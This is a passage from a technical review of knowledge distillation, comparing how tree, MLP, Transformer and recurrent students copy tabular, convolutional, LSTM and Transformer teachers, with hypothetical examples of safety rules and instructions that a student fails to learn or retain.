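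Rotation invariance explains much of this weakness. Rotating a table replaces each column with a weighted mixture of all the columns while preserving the distances between rows. The first layer of an MLP already computes weighted sums of the columns, so rotating its weights to match gives exactly the same outputs. If the initial weights are random with no preferred direction, the network learns equally well from either version of the table. It therefore has no built-in preference for rules that use a single column, such as age, over rules that use an arbitrary mixture, and it has to learn from the data which directions to ignore. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite Andrew Ng's 2004 theorem that the number of examples any rotation-invariant learner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

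A tree tests one column at a time, so a useless column does no harm unless the tree splits on it. This also makes trees sensitive to rotation, which mixes the columns together. An age limit of 65 is a single threshold in the original table, but in a rotated one it becomes a slanted boundary that the tree can only approximate with many small steps. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated their datasets at random, the networks outperformed the trees, reversing the original ranking. The advantage of trees therefore depends on columns that are meaningful on their own.

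The effect of useless columns also depends on the strength of the training signal. In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) searched simulated particle collisions for traces of a new particle. They scored each classifier by how much it would improve the statistical significance of a discovery. In the hard version, the classifier had to distinguish a sample of pure background from one with 772 signal events among about 120,000 background events, without knowing which events were signal. The boosted trees reached a score of 15. Adding five columns of random noise reduced the network's best score to below 4, while the boosted trees still did clearly better than chance with 50. In the easy version, where every event was correctly labeled and there were no noise columns, the trees and the network did equally well. A teacher's labels are usually a strong signal too, so the gap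 between two students could be smaller than the gap between the same models trained on noisy data.

Tabular foundation models changed the ranking again. In the benchmark by Tanna and colleagues, TabICLv2 scored well above every tree ensemble. Prior Labs reports that, with both at default settings, TabPFN-2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. These models are neural networks, so neural networks can handle irregular tables.

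Two differences between TabPFN-2.5 and a plain MLP probably explain much of this. TabPFN-2.5 processes small groups of columns separately before combining them, and Grinsztajn and colleagues had already observed that treating columns separately removes rotation invariance. It was also trained on synthetic tables, so it starts each new table with a prior about what real tables look like instead of random weights. An MLP student has neither advantage and can only pick up their effects through the teacher's labels.

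### How well the students copied

During distillation, a teacher that learns in context mostly repeats the correct label for any row already in its input table, because the label is there too. Tanna and colleagues describe teachers that give more than 99.9% probability to the true class here, which makes the soft labels almost identical to the true ones. To avoid this, the developer can use out-of-fold labelling, which divides the table into five parts and has the teacher label each part using only the other four. The student's labels then come from five slightly different teachers, each missing a fifth of the data, so even a student that reproduced them perfectly wouldn't exactly match the teacher that uses the full table.

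Tanna and colleagues applied this method to 153 classification datasets and measured AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Learned from | Mean AUC on 153 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (teacher) | true labels, in context | 0.908 |
| XGBoost student | TabICLv2 and true labels | 0.882 |
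| CatBoost | true labels only | 0.876 |
| XGBoost | true labels only | 0.872 |
| MLP student | TabICLv2 and true labels | 0.842 |
| Logistic regression | true labels only | 0.810 |

Distillation raised XGBoost's score from 0.872 to 0.882, closing a little over a quarter of its gap to the teacher. The MLP student scored lower than boosted trees trained without a teacher. The benchmark has no score for an MLP trained on true labels across all 153 datasets, so it doesn't show whether distillation helped the network.

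Results also differed widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. On tables with up to 21 features, the XGBoost student beat CatBoost by 0.011 on average, but on wider tables by only 0.001. On one small medical survey with nine features, the student scored higher than its teacher, 0.774 to 0.766. On a set of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, the student scored 0.950, below both its teacher (0.972) and CatBoost alone (0.978).

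Tanna and colleagues conclude that students rank in exactly the same order as their teachers, but their full results contradict this for MLPs. TabICLv2 was the best teacher, but its MLP student had an AUC of 0.842, while the MLPs taught by two weaker teachers, TabPFNv2.6 and LimiX, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.845. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they at least don't support choosing a teacher without considering the student.

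A companion study, *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), used 19 health datasets and six teachers. Besides AUC, it measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. It also measured how much demographic groups differed in how often the model predicted a positive outcome and in the model's error rates.

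| Measure | Teachers | LightGBM students (boosted trees) | MLP students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the teacher's AUC retained | | 98.8–99.6% | 89.6–90.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.053–0.056 | 0.058–0.063 | 0.123–0.125 |
| Calibration error after rescaling | 0.053–0.055 | 0.057–0.061 | 0.072–0.076 |
| Average change in the gap in positive predictions | | −0.013 | −0.034 |
| Average change in the gap in error rates | | −0.014 | +0.041 |

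The AUC figures cover the 16 datasets with two classes, and the calibration and fairness figures cover smaller subsets. The MLPs were overconfident, mostly on the larger datasets, and a single temperature adjustment after training removed much, but not all, of this overconfidence. The MLPs also made positive predictions at more similar rates across groups, but their errors were less evenly distributed. A patient in one group could therefore be worse off with the MLP even where its positive prediction rates looked fairer.

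None of these numbers measures fidelity. Calibration and group gaps show some average differences between teacher and student. Only a row-by-row comparison would show which rows each student got wrong and whether those rows lie near sharp jumps in the teacher's function.

### Architecture or training recipe?

The benchmarks do not establish that spectral bias explains these results, because the tree and MLP students differed in more than architecture. Under that explanation, the trees copied the teacher's irregular patterns and the MLPs smoothed them away.

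The MLP and tree students also minimized different losses. The MLPs learned from a mixture of true labels and softened teacher probabilities, much like the standard distillation loss. The tree programs fitted the teacher's logits by squared error. In the health study, the trees did badly on one three-class task, a kidney disease dataset with 400 rows. The teacher, TabPFNv2.5, had an AUC of 0.985, while its LightGBM student had only 0.749. Tanna and colleagues attribute the failure to this way of fitting the labels and expect a proper multiclass loss to fix it.

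Unstable training is a likelier explanation than excess smoothness for the MLP students' failure on the health data. Logistic regression is the smoothest model in the comparison, since it can only draw a straight boundary between two classes, so it should have done at least as badly if smoothness were the problem. Instead, it reached an AUC of 0.857 on the datasets with two classes, while the best MLP student of a single teacher reached 0.795. On three datasets with fewer than 750 rows and at most eight features, the MLP results varied widely between runs, and some students' predictions became almost random. In the larger benchmark the MLPs did beat logistic regression, so smoothness remains a possible explanation there.

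Soft labels may have made the MLP student perform worse. Tanna and colleagues tested variants of their recipe on five small datasets with TabPFNv2.6 as the teacher. The MLP's AUC was 0.829 with the full recipe and 0.863 with the weight on the soft labels set to zero. The best MLP student therefore learned almost entirely from the true labels. The difference of 0.034 is nearly as large as the 0.040 gap between the XGBoost and MLP students in the main benchmark, but results on five small datasets don't establish that the same change would close that gap.

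Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, found the opposite. They distilled TabPFN into very small MLPs, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, on six datasets. Soft labels improved AUC on all six, by 0.021 to 0.070, and the students retained 96.8% to 100% of the teacher's AUC. They used a fixed temperature and only ten passes over the data, whereas Tanna and colleagues varied the temperature from row to row and used more training techniques. It is unclear which of these differences reversed the result.

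Their six datasets include the internet advertisements dataset, on which the XGBoost student had done poorly. The MLP student scored 0.9845 on it, against 0.9858 for its teacher, which shows that an MLP can copy a tabular foundation model closely, on average, even from a table with more than 1,500 columns. The XGBoost and MLP experiments used different teachers and data splits, so their results are not a fair comparison of trees and networks. Dey and Kumar add that similar overall scores can hide wider gaps in error rates between racial groups.

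In *GEAR*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the training procedure matters. They reasoned that a small table provides too few points at which to compare the student with the teacher, so they used a separate model to generate up to 40 artificial rows for each real one and had the teacher label them. The student first learned to imitate the teacher on the artificial rows, then continued training on the real ones with a mixture of true labels and out-of-fold teacher labels.

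On tasks with two classes, the resulting MLPs beat MLPs trained on true labels by 0.018 to 0.020 in AUC. They beat MLPs distilled on the real rows alone by about as much, so the real rows alone had barely helped the networks, though they had improved trees by 0.007 to 0.011. With artificial rows from the same program, the large gap between trees and networks disappeared, and all three kinds of student overtook CatBoost by similar margins: 0.0087 for MLPs, 0.0084 for XGBoost and 0.0074 for LightGBM.

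Underspecification explains this at least as well as spectral bias does. More labelled points leave the student fewer ways to differ from the teacher, so its inductive biases matter less. The MLPs in this study were also larger than those of Dey and Kumar and used layer normalization, so here too the architecture and the training recipe changed together. The trees' advantage did not disappear in every case. With three or more classes, LightGBM students still did worse than LightGBM trained on true labels, again probably because of how LightGBM fits the teacher's probabilities.

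A cleaner experiment would repeat the smoothing test of Grinsztajn and colleagues with a teacher. Researchers would smooth the teacher's outputs before distillation, train both students on the same rows with the same loss, and measure how closely each agrees with the original teacher. If spectral bias causes the gap, smoothing should reduce the trees' fidelity more than the networks'.

### What happens when the population changes

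All these scores come from test rows drawn from the same source as the training rows. Tanna and colleagues state that they did not test whether their findings hold under distribution shift. GEAR's artificial rows do not test this either, because the generator is meant to produce rows that resemble the real table. Qin and colleagues prove a bound in which a mismatch between artificial and real rows adds error that more rows cannot remove. Their method therefore discourages the unusual inputs needed to see how a student behaves outside the training distribution.

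*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests the teacher, TabPFN, without distillation on data from three US states. When the labelled table and the new rows came from the same state, TabPFN scored 79.6 out of 100 on average and 66.8 on the subpopulation where it did worst. When they came from different states, these scores fell to 78.2 and 64.2. Some transfers lowered the score much more than average. On rows from Massachusetts, TabPFN scored 83.0 with a table from the same state and 78.0 with one from Arizona.

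To separate a student's own errors from those it inherits from the teacher, researchers would have to run both models on the same off-distribution rows and count the cases where the teacher is right and the student is wrong.

When the population changes, the new rows may all lie within the old range but fall much more often in regions that were rare before. This is often a different problem from the one in the protein experiment, where boosted trees did badly on out-of-range inputs. The student's performance then depends on how well it learned those regions, and spectral bias gives some reason to worry that networks learned them poorly.

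### When safe behaviour lies in a narrow exception

The benchmarks did not test safety rules, so what follows is an inference from the mechanism. Suppose an aligned teacher controls the speed of a turbine. It allows any speed an operator requests, except within a narrow band where resonance would shake the machine apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the band runs from 0.60 to 0.61. The teacher outputs 1 for "allow" and 0 for "refuse", and the student allows a request when its output is above 0.5.

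A dip this narrow consists mostly of high-frequency waves. To reproduce about 90% of its variance, a network has to learn waves with up to 100 cycles across the range. Under the 1/k² rule, when the student has fully learned the single-cycle wave (exponent 9, as before), its output in the middle of the band is still about 0.90. The output falls below 0.5 only after training nearly 40 times as long, so a student that stops earlier allows every speed.

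If requests are spread evenly, such a student agrees with its teacher 99% of the time. If a new operator runs the turbine close to resonance and 30% of requests fall in the band, agreement drops to 70%, and every disagreement is dangerous. All of these requests are still within the range of the distillation data.

A tree can isolate the band with only two thresholds, one at each edge. In a table of 8,000 evenly spread requests, about 80 rows fall inside the band, enough for a tree learner to detect it. In a table of 1,000, only about ten do, and a learner that requires at least 20 rows per leaf could not put them in a separate leaf. A tree is therefore the better student for this teacher only if the table contains enough rows from the band.

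How the table represents the exception matters as much as the exception's width. If the table has a column that is 1 near resonance and 0 elsewhere, a network can learn the rule from that column without any fast waves. Many safety rules in real tables probably depend on a column like this, for example "never prescribe this drug to a pregnant patient". The risk is greatest when a rule depends on a narrow range of a continuous quantity, or on a rare combination of column values.

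The student that allows every speed would break the turbine, but this is better described as a failure to learn part of the teacher's rule than as goal misgeneralization. Its behaviour does fit the goal "always do what the operator asks", which matches the teacher's goal almost everywhere in the distillation data, and it is fully competent at carrying out requests. But the definition of goal misgeneralization used by Shah and colleagues requires the student to be able to do the intended task, and this student can't do it in the band because it never learned to recognize the band.

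Smoothing can also help when the teacher refuses requests in some narrow band by mistake. A tree may copy the mistake, while a network whose training is stopped early does not learn it, much as the networks of Rahaman and colleagues learned the correct digits before the noise. A developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether a narrow exception is a safety rule or an error. A developer who knows where the safety rules apply can have the teacher label many extra inputs there, then compare teacher and student on those inputs separately rather than averaging over the whole table.

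## Convolutional and recurrent teachers with students of another architecture

The MLP students of tabular foundation models could pick up their teachers' inductive biases only from labels. The best evidence that labels can carry such a bias comes from Abnar and colleagues. They chose tasks on which one architecture's bias clearly helps, then used a model with that architecture to teach a model whose architecture lacks the bias. The students learned only from the teacher's soft labels, without true labels. Unlike students in methods that match gradients or internal representations, they had no access to the teacher's internals.

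### Shifted and rescaled digits

The first teacher was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common design for image tasks. A CNN slides small filters across the image, here three pixels by three, and uses the same weights at every position. If a handwritten 7 moves two pixels to the right, the pattern of filter responses also moves two pixels to the right. This property is called translation equivariance. For a convolutional layer c and a shift S, it means that

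c(S(x)) = S(c(x))

apart from effects at the image's edge. Near the end, this teacher averages the responses over all positions, so its answer hardly depends on where the digit is.

The student was an MLP with three fully connected layers. An MLP has a separate weight for each pixel, so what it learns about ink in one place does not carry over to another. It could imitate a convolution if most of its weights were zero and the rest repeated across positions, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it towards that solution.

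Abnar and colleagues trained both models on MNIST, a collection of centred handwritten digits. They then tested the models on shifted and rescaled digits and averaged the accuracies over four runs.

| Model | MNIST | Rescaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN without a teacher | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| MLP without a teacher | 0.985 | 0.794 | 0.373 |
| MLP with a CNN teacher | 0.988 | 0.904 | 0.510 |
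| MLP with an MLP teacher | 0.985 | 0.839 | 0.395 |
| CNN with an MLP teacher | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.976 |

On rescaled digits, the CNN's labels closed about 65% of the gap between the two architectures ((0.904 − 0.794)/(0.962 − 0.794)). On shifted digits, they closed only about 23%. Some of this gain comes from distillation in general, because an MLP teacher closed 27% of the gap on rescaled digits and 4% on shifted digits. That leaves about 39% and 19% specific to the CNN teacher.

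This barely shows on the ordinary MNIST test, where the teacher gets 0.8% of digits wrong and the student 1.2%, so they can disagree on at most 2%. On shifted digits, their accuracies imply that they disagree on at least 47%. The teacher is right almost everywhere and the student matches it closely on the familiar distribution, so two of the three conditions for a wrong goal are met. The third is not, because a student that misreads half of the shifted digits isn't competently doing some other task.

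The last row of the table reverses the roles, with a CNN student learning from an MLP. Such an MLP classifies only about 37% of shifted digits correctly, but the CNN student scored 97.6% on them. The MLP's labels on centred digits were compatible with a rule that ignores position, and the CNN's bias led it to that rule. This improved accuracy here, but suppose an aligned teacher accepts a cross on a form as consent only if it is in the right box. If every cross in the distillation data is in that box, a student with this CNN's bias would probably accept a cross anywhere as consent.

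### What soft labels can carry

Soft labels pass on some of the teacher's bias because they show which inputs the teacher treats as similar. If the teacher gives nearly the same probabilities for a slanted 7 and an upright 7, including the small probabilities that each is a 1 or a 9, a student that reproduces both labels has to treat two quite different sets of pixels alike. Over thousands of images, such constraints narrow the range of students that fit the labels.

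Abnar and colleagues found signs of this narrowing in the students' weights. They trained two MLPs from the same initial weights but with different random seeds, then mixed their final weights in varying proportions. Without a teacher, the mixtures had a much higher loss than either network, which suggests that the networks had reached separate solutions. With a shared teacher, the mixtures did nearly as well as the original networks. This also happened when the teacher was an MLP, so the teacher's labels can narrow the range of solutions without leading the student to one that handles shifted digits.

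No label can teach the student about a part of the input that never varies. Consider one unit in the first layer of the MLP, which computes h = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ from the pixel values xᵢ. The gradient of the loss L with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂h) · xᵢ

If pixel i is blank in every training image, and blank pixels are zero, this gradient is always zero. Soft labels change its first factor but not its second, the pixel value. So the weight keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalizes large weights. When a shifted digit puts ink on that pixel, the student uses a weight that training never fitted to the data. The CNN avoids this problem because ink anywhere in the image trains the same filter weights.

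This is probably also why rescaled digits were easier for the student. A digit that shrinks around its centre still falls on pixels that the student has learned to use, while a shifted digit may not. Abnar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A developer could fix the problem by shifting the training images and having the CNN label them. The CNN would label about 98% of them correctly, so no person would have to label any. But the developer would need to know in advance that shifts matter. Rocha and colleagues similarly argue that an architecture's built-in symmetries work only where the designer supplied the right structure.

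### LSTM teachers and Transformer students

The second experiment used language. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal summary, the hidden state, as it goes. The teacher was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design. Abnar and colleagues divide the recurrent bias into three parts:

- Sequentiality: the network has to process the tokens in order.
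- Memory bottleneck: it has no direct access to earlier tokens, only to what the hidden state preserves of them.
- Recursion: it applies the same function at every step.

A standard Transformer has none of these. Attention gives each position direct access to other tokens, the model processes the whole text in parallel, and each layer has its own weights. It gets word order only from positional encodings, signals that mark each token's place.

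The task was to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. An agreement attractor is a noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Abnar and colleagues trained on about 121,000 sentences and tested on about a million. They grouped the test sentences by number of attractors and averaged the accuracy over the groups, so rare, difficult sentences counted as much as common, easy ones. The test sentences came from the same source as the training data, so this is a milder shift than moving the digits.

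In one version, the models only had to classify the missing verb as singular or plural. The Transformers got at least 99.5% of the training sentences right, and the LSTM got 98.6%. But the standard Transformer's attractor score was only 0.717, compared with 0.928 for the LSTM. The Transformer's lower score therefore reflects how it generalized, rather than a worse fit to the training data.

In the other version, the models learned to predict every next word, and the researchers checked whether the correct verb form was more probable than the incorrect one. These are the attractor scores:

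| Student | Without a teacher | With an LSTM teacher | With a Transformer teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.919 | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Small Transformer | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.883 |
| LSTM | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.908 |
| Small LSTM | 0.937 | 0.922 | 0.899 |

All four students did better with the LSTM teacher than with the Transformer teacher, by 0.019 to 0.037. But only the larger Transformer did better with the LSTM teacher than with no teacher, closing half of its gap to the LSTM. Distillation itself hurt performance in this setup, since even an LSTM did worse with an LSTM teacher than with none. The LSTM's labels did not help the small Transformer enough to offset this harm.

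The larger Transformer got its highest attractor score, 0.932, from the small LSTM teacher, even though that LSTM predicted words worst of all the models. The small Transformer predicted words best, but as a teacher it raised the score only to 0.920. The student's gain was therefore specific to agreement, and not the result of learning from a better language model.

The classification version included two modified Transformers. The first attended only to earlier words, which made it sequential. The second also reused the same weights in every layer, which made it recursive. Scores for this version are plain accuracy over all test sentences.

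| Student | Parts of the recurrent bias it has | Without a teacher | With an LSTM teacher | Share of gap to LSTM closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | none | 0.954 | 0.960 | 24% |
| Sequential Transformer | sequentiality | 0.964 | 0.972 | 62% |
| Sequential, recursive Transformer | sequentiality, recursion | 0.969 | 0.975 | 73% |

The gains are all about the same size, between 0.006 and 0.008. The shares differ mostly because the students with higher shares start closer to the LSTM, whose own accuracy was 0.977. The shares are therefore only weak evidence that a student takes on more of a bias if it already has part of it.

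Abnar and colleagues compared the models' internal representations to see whether the students had copied more than outputs. They ran each model on 1,000 sentences and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. They then measured how similar the activations were for each pair of sentences and compared these patterns of similarity across models. In the word-prediction version, the representations of Transformers with LSTM teachers moved away from those of ordinary Transformers and towards those of LSTMs. In the classification version, the students' mistakes also overlapped more with the LSTM's. The paper presents the comparison of representations only as a two-dimensional map, which shows the direction of the change better than its size.

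A wrong goal is easier to imagine here than with the digits, because a student that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get most ordinary sentences right but fail systematically on attractors. The Transformers evidently did not follow this rule consistently, since their attractor scores would have been far lower. They mostly made the verb agree with the subject, with more mistakes when another noun intervened.

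### Architecture and the length of the input

The agreement experiment does not show what happens on sentences longer than any in training. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 artificial tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. The simplest tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. Harder ones need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, or a tape, where the machine can reach every item.

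| Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with a stack | RNN with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Sort the symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

RNN means a plain recurrent network. The figures are percentages of correct symbols on the longer strings, from the best of at least ten training runs. Guessing gives 50% on the first three tasks and 20% on sorting. Architecture predicted much of the pattern. Plain RNNs handled tasks that need only a fixed set of states, RNNs with a stack could also reverse strings, and RNNs with a tape could also duplicate them. Transformers fit the hierarchy poorly, since they failed at one of the simplest tasks and succeeded at sorting.

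The first task, parity, needs only one bit of memory, which flips at every 1. Delétang and colleagues found that the hidden states of an RNN that had solved it formed four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol. This mechanism works for strings of any length. The Transformer did hardly better than chance with any of five approaches to positional encoding. The researchers suspect that longer strings produce position signals that were absent from training. On the string-reversal task, the Transformer's first-layer activations at length 50 resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different. If the researchers are right, unseen positions affect the Transformer in the same way that the blank pixels affected the MLP.

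Delétang and colleagues trained their models on the correct rule's outputs rather than by distillation, so the rule acted as the teacher, as it did in the curve-fitting experiments. An LSTM teacher would probably not help a Transformer learn parity, because an LSTM that has mastered the task is so confident that its soft labels would add little to the correct ones.

Each of these networks was trained from scratch on one task, and reporting the best run overstated how well all of them typically performed. Delétang and colleagues also caution that when a network failed, a solution might still exist that their training procedure did not find.

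### Transformers copied into recurrent models

Developers now more often distill in the opposite direction, from a Transformer into a recurrent model. A Transformer stores a record of every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text, while a recurrent model uses a fixed amount. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Transformer, into a recurrent student. They copied most of the teacher's weights, replaced its attention layers with recurrent ones, trained the new layers to match the originals' outputs, and then distilled the whole model on the teacher's probabilities. The student therefore received much more than its teacher's answers, unlike the students of Abnar and colleagues.

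| Test | Teacher | Recurrent student |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| Average of five other short benchmarks | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| RULER with 16,384 tokens of text | 69.7 | 16.5 |

RULER consists largely of "needle in a haystack" problems, in which a model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. The student's score fell from 39.7 at 4,096 tokens to 26.1 at 8,192, a weakness that was almost invisible in its scores on the short benchmarks.

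A second conversion suggests that the lack of long texts in training was not enough by itself to cause the recurrent student's trouble with them. Goldstein and colleagues used the same recipe, with training texts of at most 4,096 tokens, to give another Qwen model a different form of attention instead of a recurrent memory. This student could reliably find a hidden passkey in texts of at least 34,000 tokens, while a recurrent student trained on texts of the same length could do so only up to 8,000. The two students had different teachers, so the comparison is not exact.

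The memory bottleneck is a more likely cause. In linear attention, the simplest version of such a layer, each token contributes a key k, which serves as an address, and a value v, which is the content. The layer adds their product to a matrix S of fixed size. Looking up the item with key kⱼ then gives, for keys of length one,

S · kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ · (kᵢ · kⱼ)

The sum is interference from all the other items. It is zero for every item only if the keys are at right angles to one another, and a d-dimensional space has room for at most d such keys. Newer recurrent layers can erase or overwrite old items, but their memory is still finite, whereas a Transformer stores every key and value separately.

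Recurrent models' recall is limited by more than the size of their memory. In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a Transformer recalled all ten items in a short test, while the recurrent models recalled between one and nine. The recurrent models all stayed below the theoretical limit for their memory size, which suggests that they did not use it fully. Training explains some of this shortfall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) raised one linear-attention model's needle accuracy from 37.2% to 54.4% by changing the training procedure.

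Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, ran the cleanest test of whether the student's architecture is responsible. They distilled Llama-3.2-1B into students that kept different numbers of its 512 attention heads (units that each look up earlier tokens) and replaced the rest with state-space layers, a type of recurrent layer.

| Attention heads kept | Share of teacher's score, knowledge tasks | Share of teacher's score, retrieval-heavy tasks | Accuracy at looking up a value by its key |
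|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The student that kept every attention head lost very little recall, so distillation itself did not destroy it. The student needed only a few heads, as long as they were the right ones. Bick and colleagues chose them by switching off the teacher's heads one at a time and measuring how much worse it became at looking up values. Some of the important heads condense each item in the text into the representation of a single token, and others then find the condensed item that matches the question. According to *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), state-space models learn a similar but smoother and less precise mechanism.

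The same bottleneck was part of the bias that helped LSTMs with subject-verb agreement. It may favour compact summaries, which are enough to track whether a subject is plural but not to recall one number among thousands of words.

None of these studies tested alignment, but language models receive many of their instructions as text at the start of a long context. Suppose a user tells an assistant to ask before deleting files, and an aligned teacher still follows this instruction after 30,000 tokens of work. A recurrent student may have lost the instruction by then and delete files without asking, while doing the rest of the task well. An observer could easily conclude that the student has a different goal. If the student obeys as soon as the user repeats the instruction, it failed because it had not retained the instruction.

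Developers can repair much of the loss. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, kept 9 of the 36 attention layers in Qwen3-4B and replaced the others with recurrent ones. They distilled first on fixed texts, then switched to on-policy distillation, which used texts of up to 32,000 tokens written by the student. The student then matched its teacher on needle-in-a-haystack problems of up to 32,000 tokens, averaging 100% accuracy. An earlier student of the same teacher, which also mixed attention and recurrent layers, averaged 58%.

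On-policy training may not explain all of the improvement, because Raje and colleagues also added artificial retrieval problems of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens to the training data, so needle problems were no longer off distribution for this student. They compared on-policy and off-policy training on equal budgets only in mathematics. After 400 million tokens, the on-policy student solved 33.3% of the problems from a 2024 competition, while a student trained on text written by the teacher solved 17.5%. The repair also lowered performance on short commonsense and knowledge tests, where the final student kept only 87% of its teacher's score, compared with 94% for the earlier student.

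## Students that rely on shortcuts their teacher resists

A recurrent student can lose an instruction because its memory is too small to hold it. A student with enough memory can still depart from its teacher if another rule fits the same labels and is easier to learn. Often that rule uses a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right output in training but should not determine it. If every waterbird in the distillation data stands in front of water, a student can use only the background and still match a teacher that recognizes the birds themselves. Similarly, a Pong player can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

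### Why training favours the easier cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on the simplest rule that fits the data. Spectral bias is one form of it, in which the simple functions are those that vary slowly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when several features each predicted the label perfectly, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest one, and changing the others did not affect their answers. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved that if a straight boundary separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the single direction that defines this boundary, even when using many other, more complex features would make it more robust.

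What counts as simple depends on the learner. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Apart from a constant, the cost of describing N labels with a rule p is

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's. A shortcut with a short description wins on small datasets. The intended rule wins once N exceeds

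N* = (L_rule − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_rule)

Suppose a bird's shape takes 5,000 bits to describe and the background takes 200. Shape predicts every label, while predicting from the background requires an extra half bit per image to correct the labels. A student that prefers the shortest total description switches to shape after 4,800/0.5 = 9,600 images. If its architecture can describe shape in 2,000 bits, it switches after 3,600. If the background also predicts every label, it requires no corrections, so neither student switches however much more data of the same kind it sees.

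Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how quickly a learner picks up the rule, so a rule can be simple for one student and complex for another. They tested the theory on networks that had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five, with colour as the shortcut. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks changed cues had a correlation of 0.976.

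Simplicity bias also protected the networks in some of these tests. When complicated watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, networks used the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks only with more data. An aligned teacher that labels by the digit should prevent this switch, because no watermark can predict its labels better than the digit does. But its labels don't discourage the student from relying on a colour that always matches the digit.

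### Good teachers with misled students

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) contains the cleanest test of this with a good teacher. The teachers were standard image classifiers, and each student had to learn only five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some or all of the training photographs, with a different digit for each species (always 0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on). In the test photographs, they chose the digits at random.

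| Teacher and student | Teacher, digits on all images | Student, no digits | Student, digits on half | Student, digits on all | SubDistill student, digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 97.2 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 | 58.3 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The students in the middle columns learned only from the teacher's output probabilities, while SubDistill, a method discussed below, also uses the teacher's internal layers. The digits had almost no effect on the teachers, but the output-only students lost between half and three quarters of their accuracy when every training image contained a digit.

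Soft labels evidently did not help these students enough, although in principle they could have, because the teacher's small probabilities differ between two photographs of spoonbills even when both carry the same digit.

The low scores alone do not show whether the students followed the digit or guessed, because either would score 20%. To find out, Chormai and colleagues replaced the digit in test images with another one, blanked out other patches in turn, and recorded how the answer changed. The output-only students responded mainly to the digit. In the ResNet18 experiment, the student's internal representations also grouped images by digit instead of by bird. Both results suggest that the students had learned to read digits, although counting how often their answers matched the digit would be a more direct test.

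In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) distilled CLIP, a large vision model, into a much smaller transformer. The training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, and the theorem on linear extrapolation offers no guarantee for the missing combinations of bird and background. On the worst of the four test groups, the teacher scored 93.8% and the student 13.0%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the student was using the background systematically.

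The teacher and student rarely disagreed on combinations of bird and background seen in training. Of their 828 disagreements on the test set, 779 were on combinations absent from training. In a second task, the models labelled faces as female or male after training only on young blond women and older non-blond men. The teacher's worst-group accuracy was 91.9% and the student's was 53.4%, and 96% of their disagreements were on groups absent from training.

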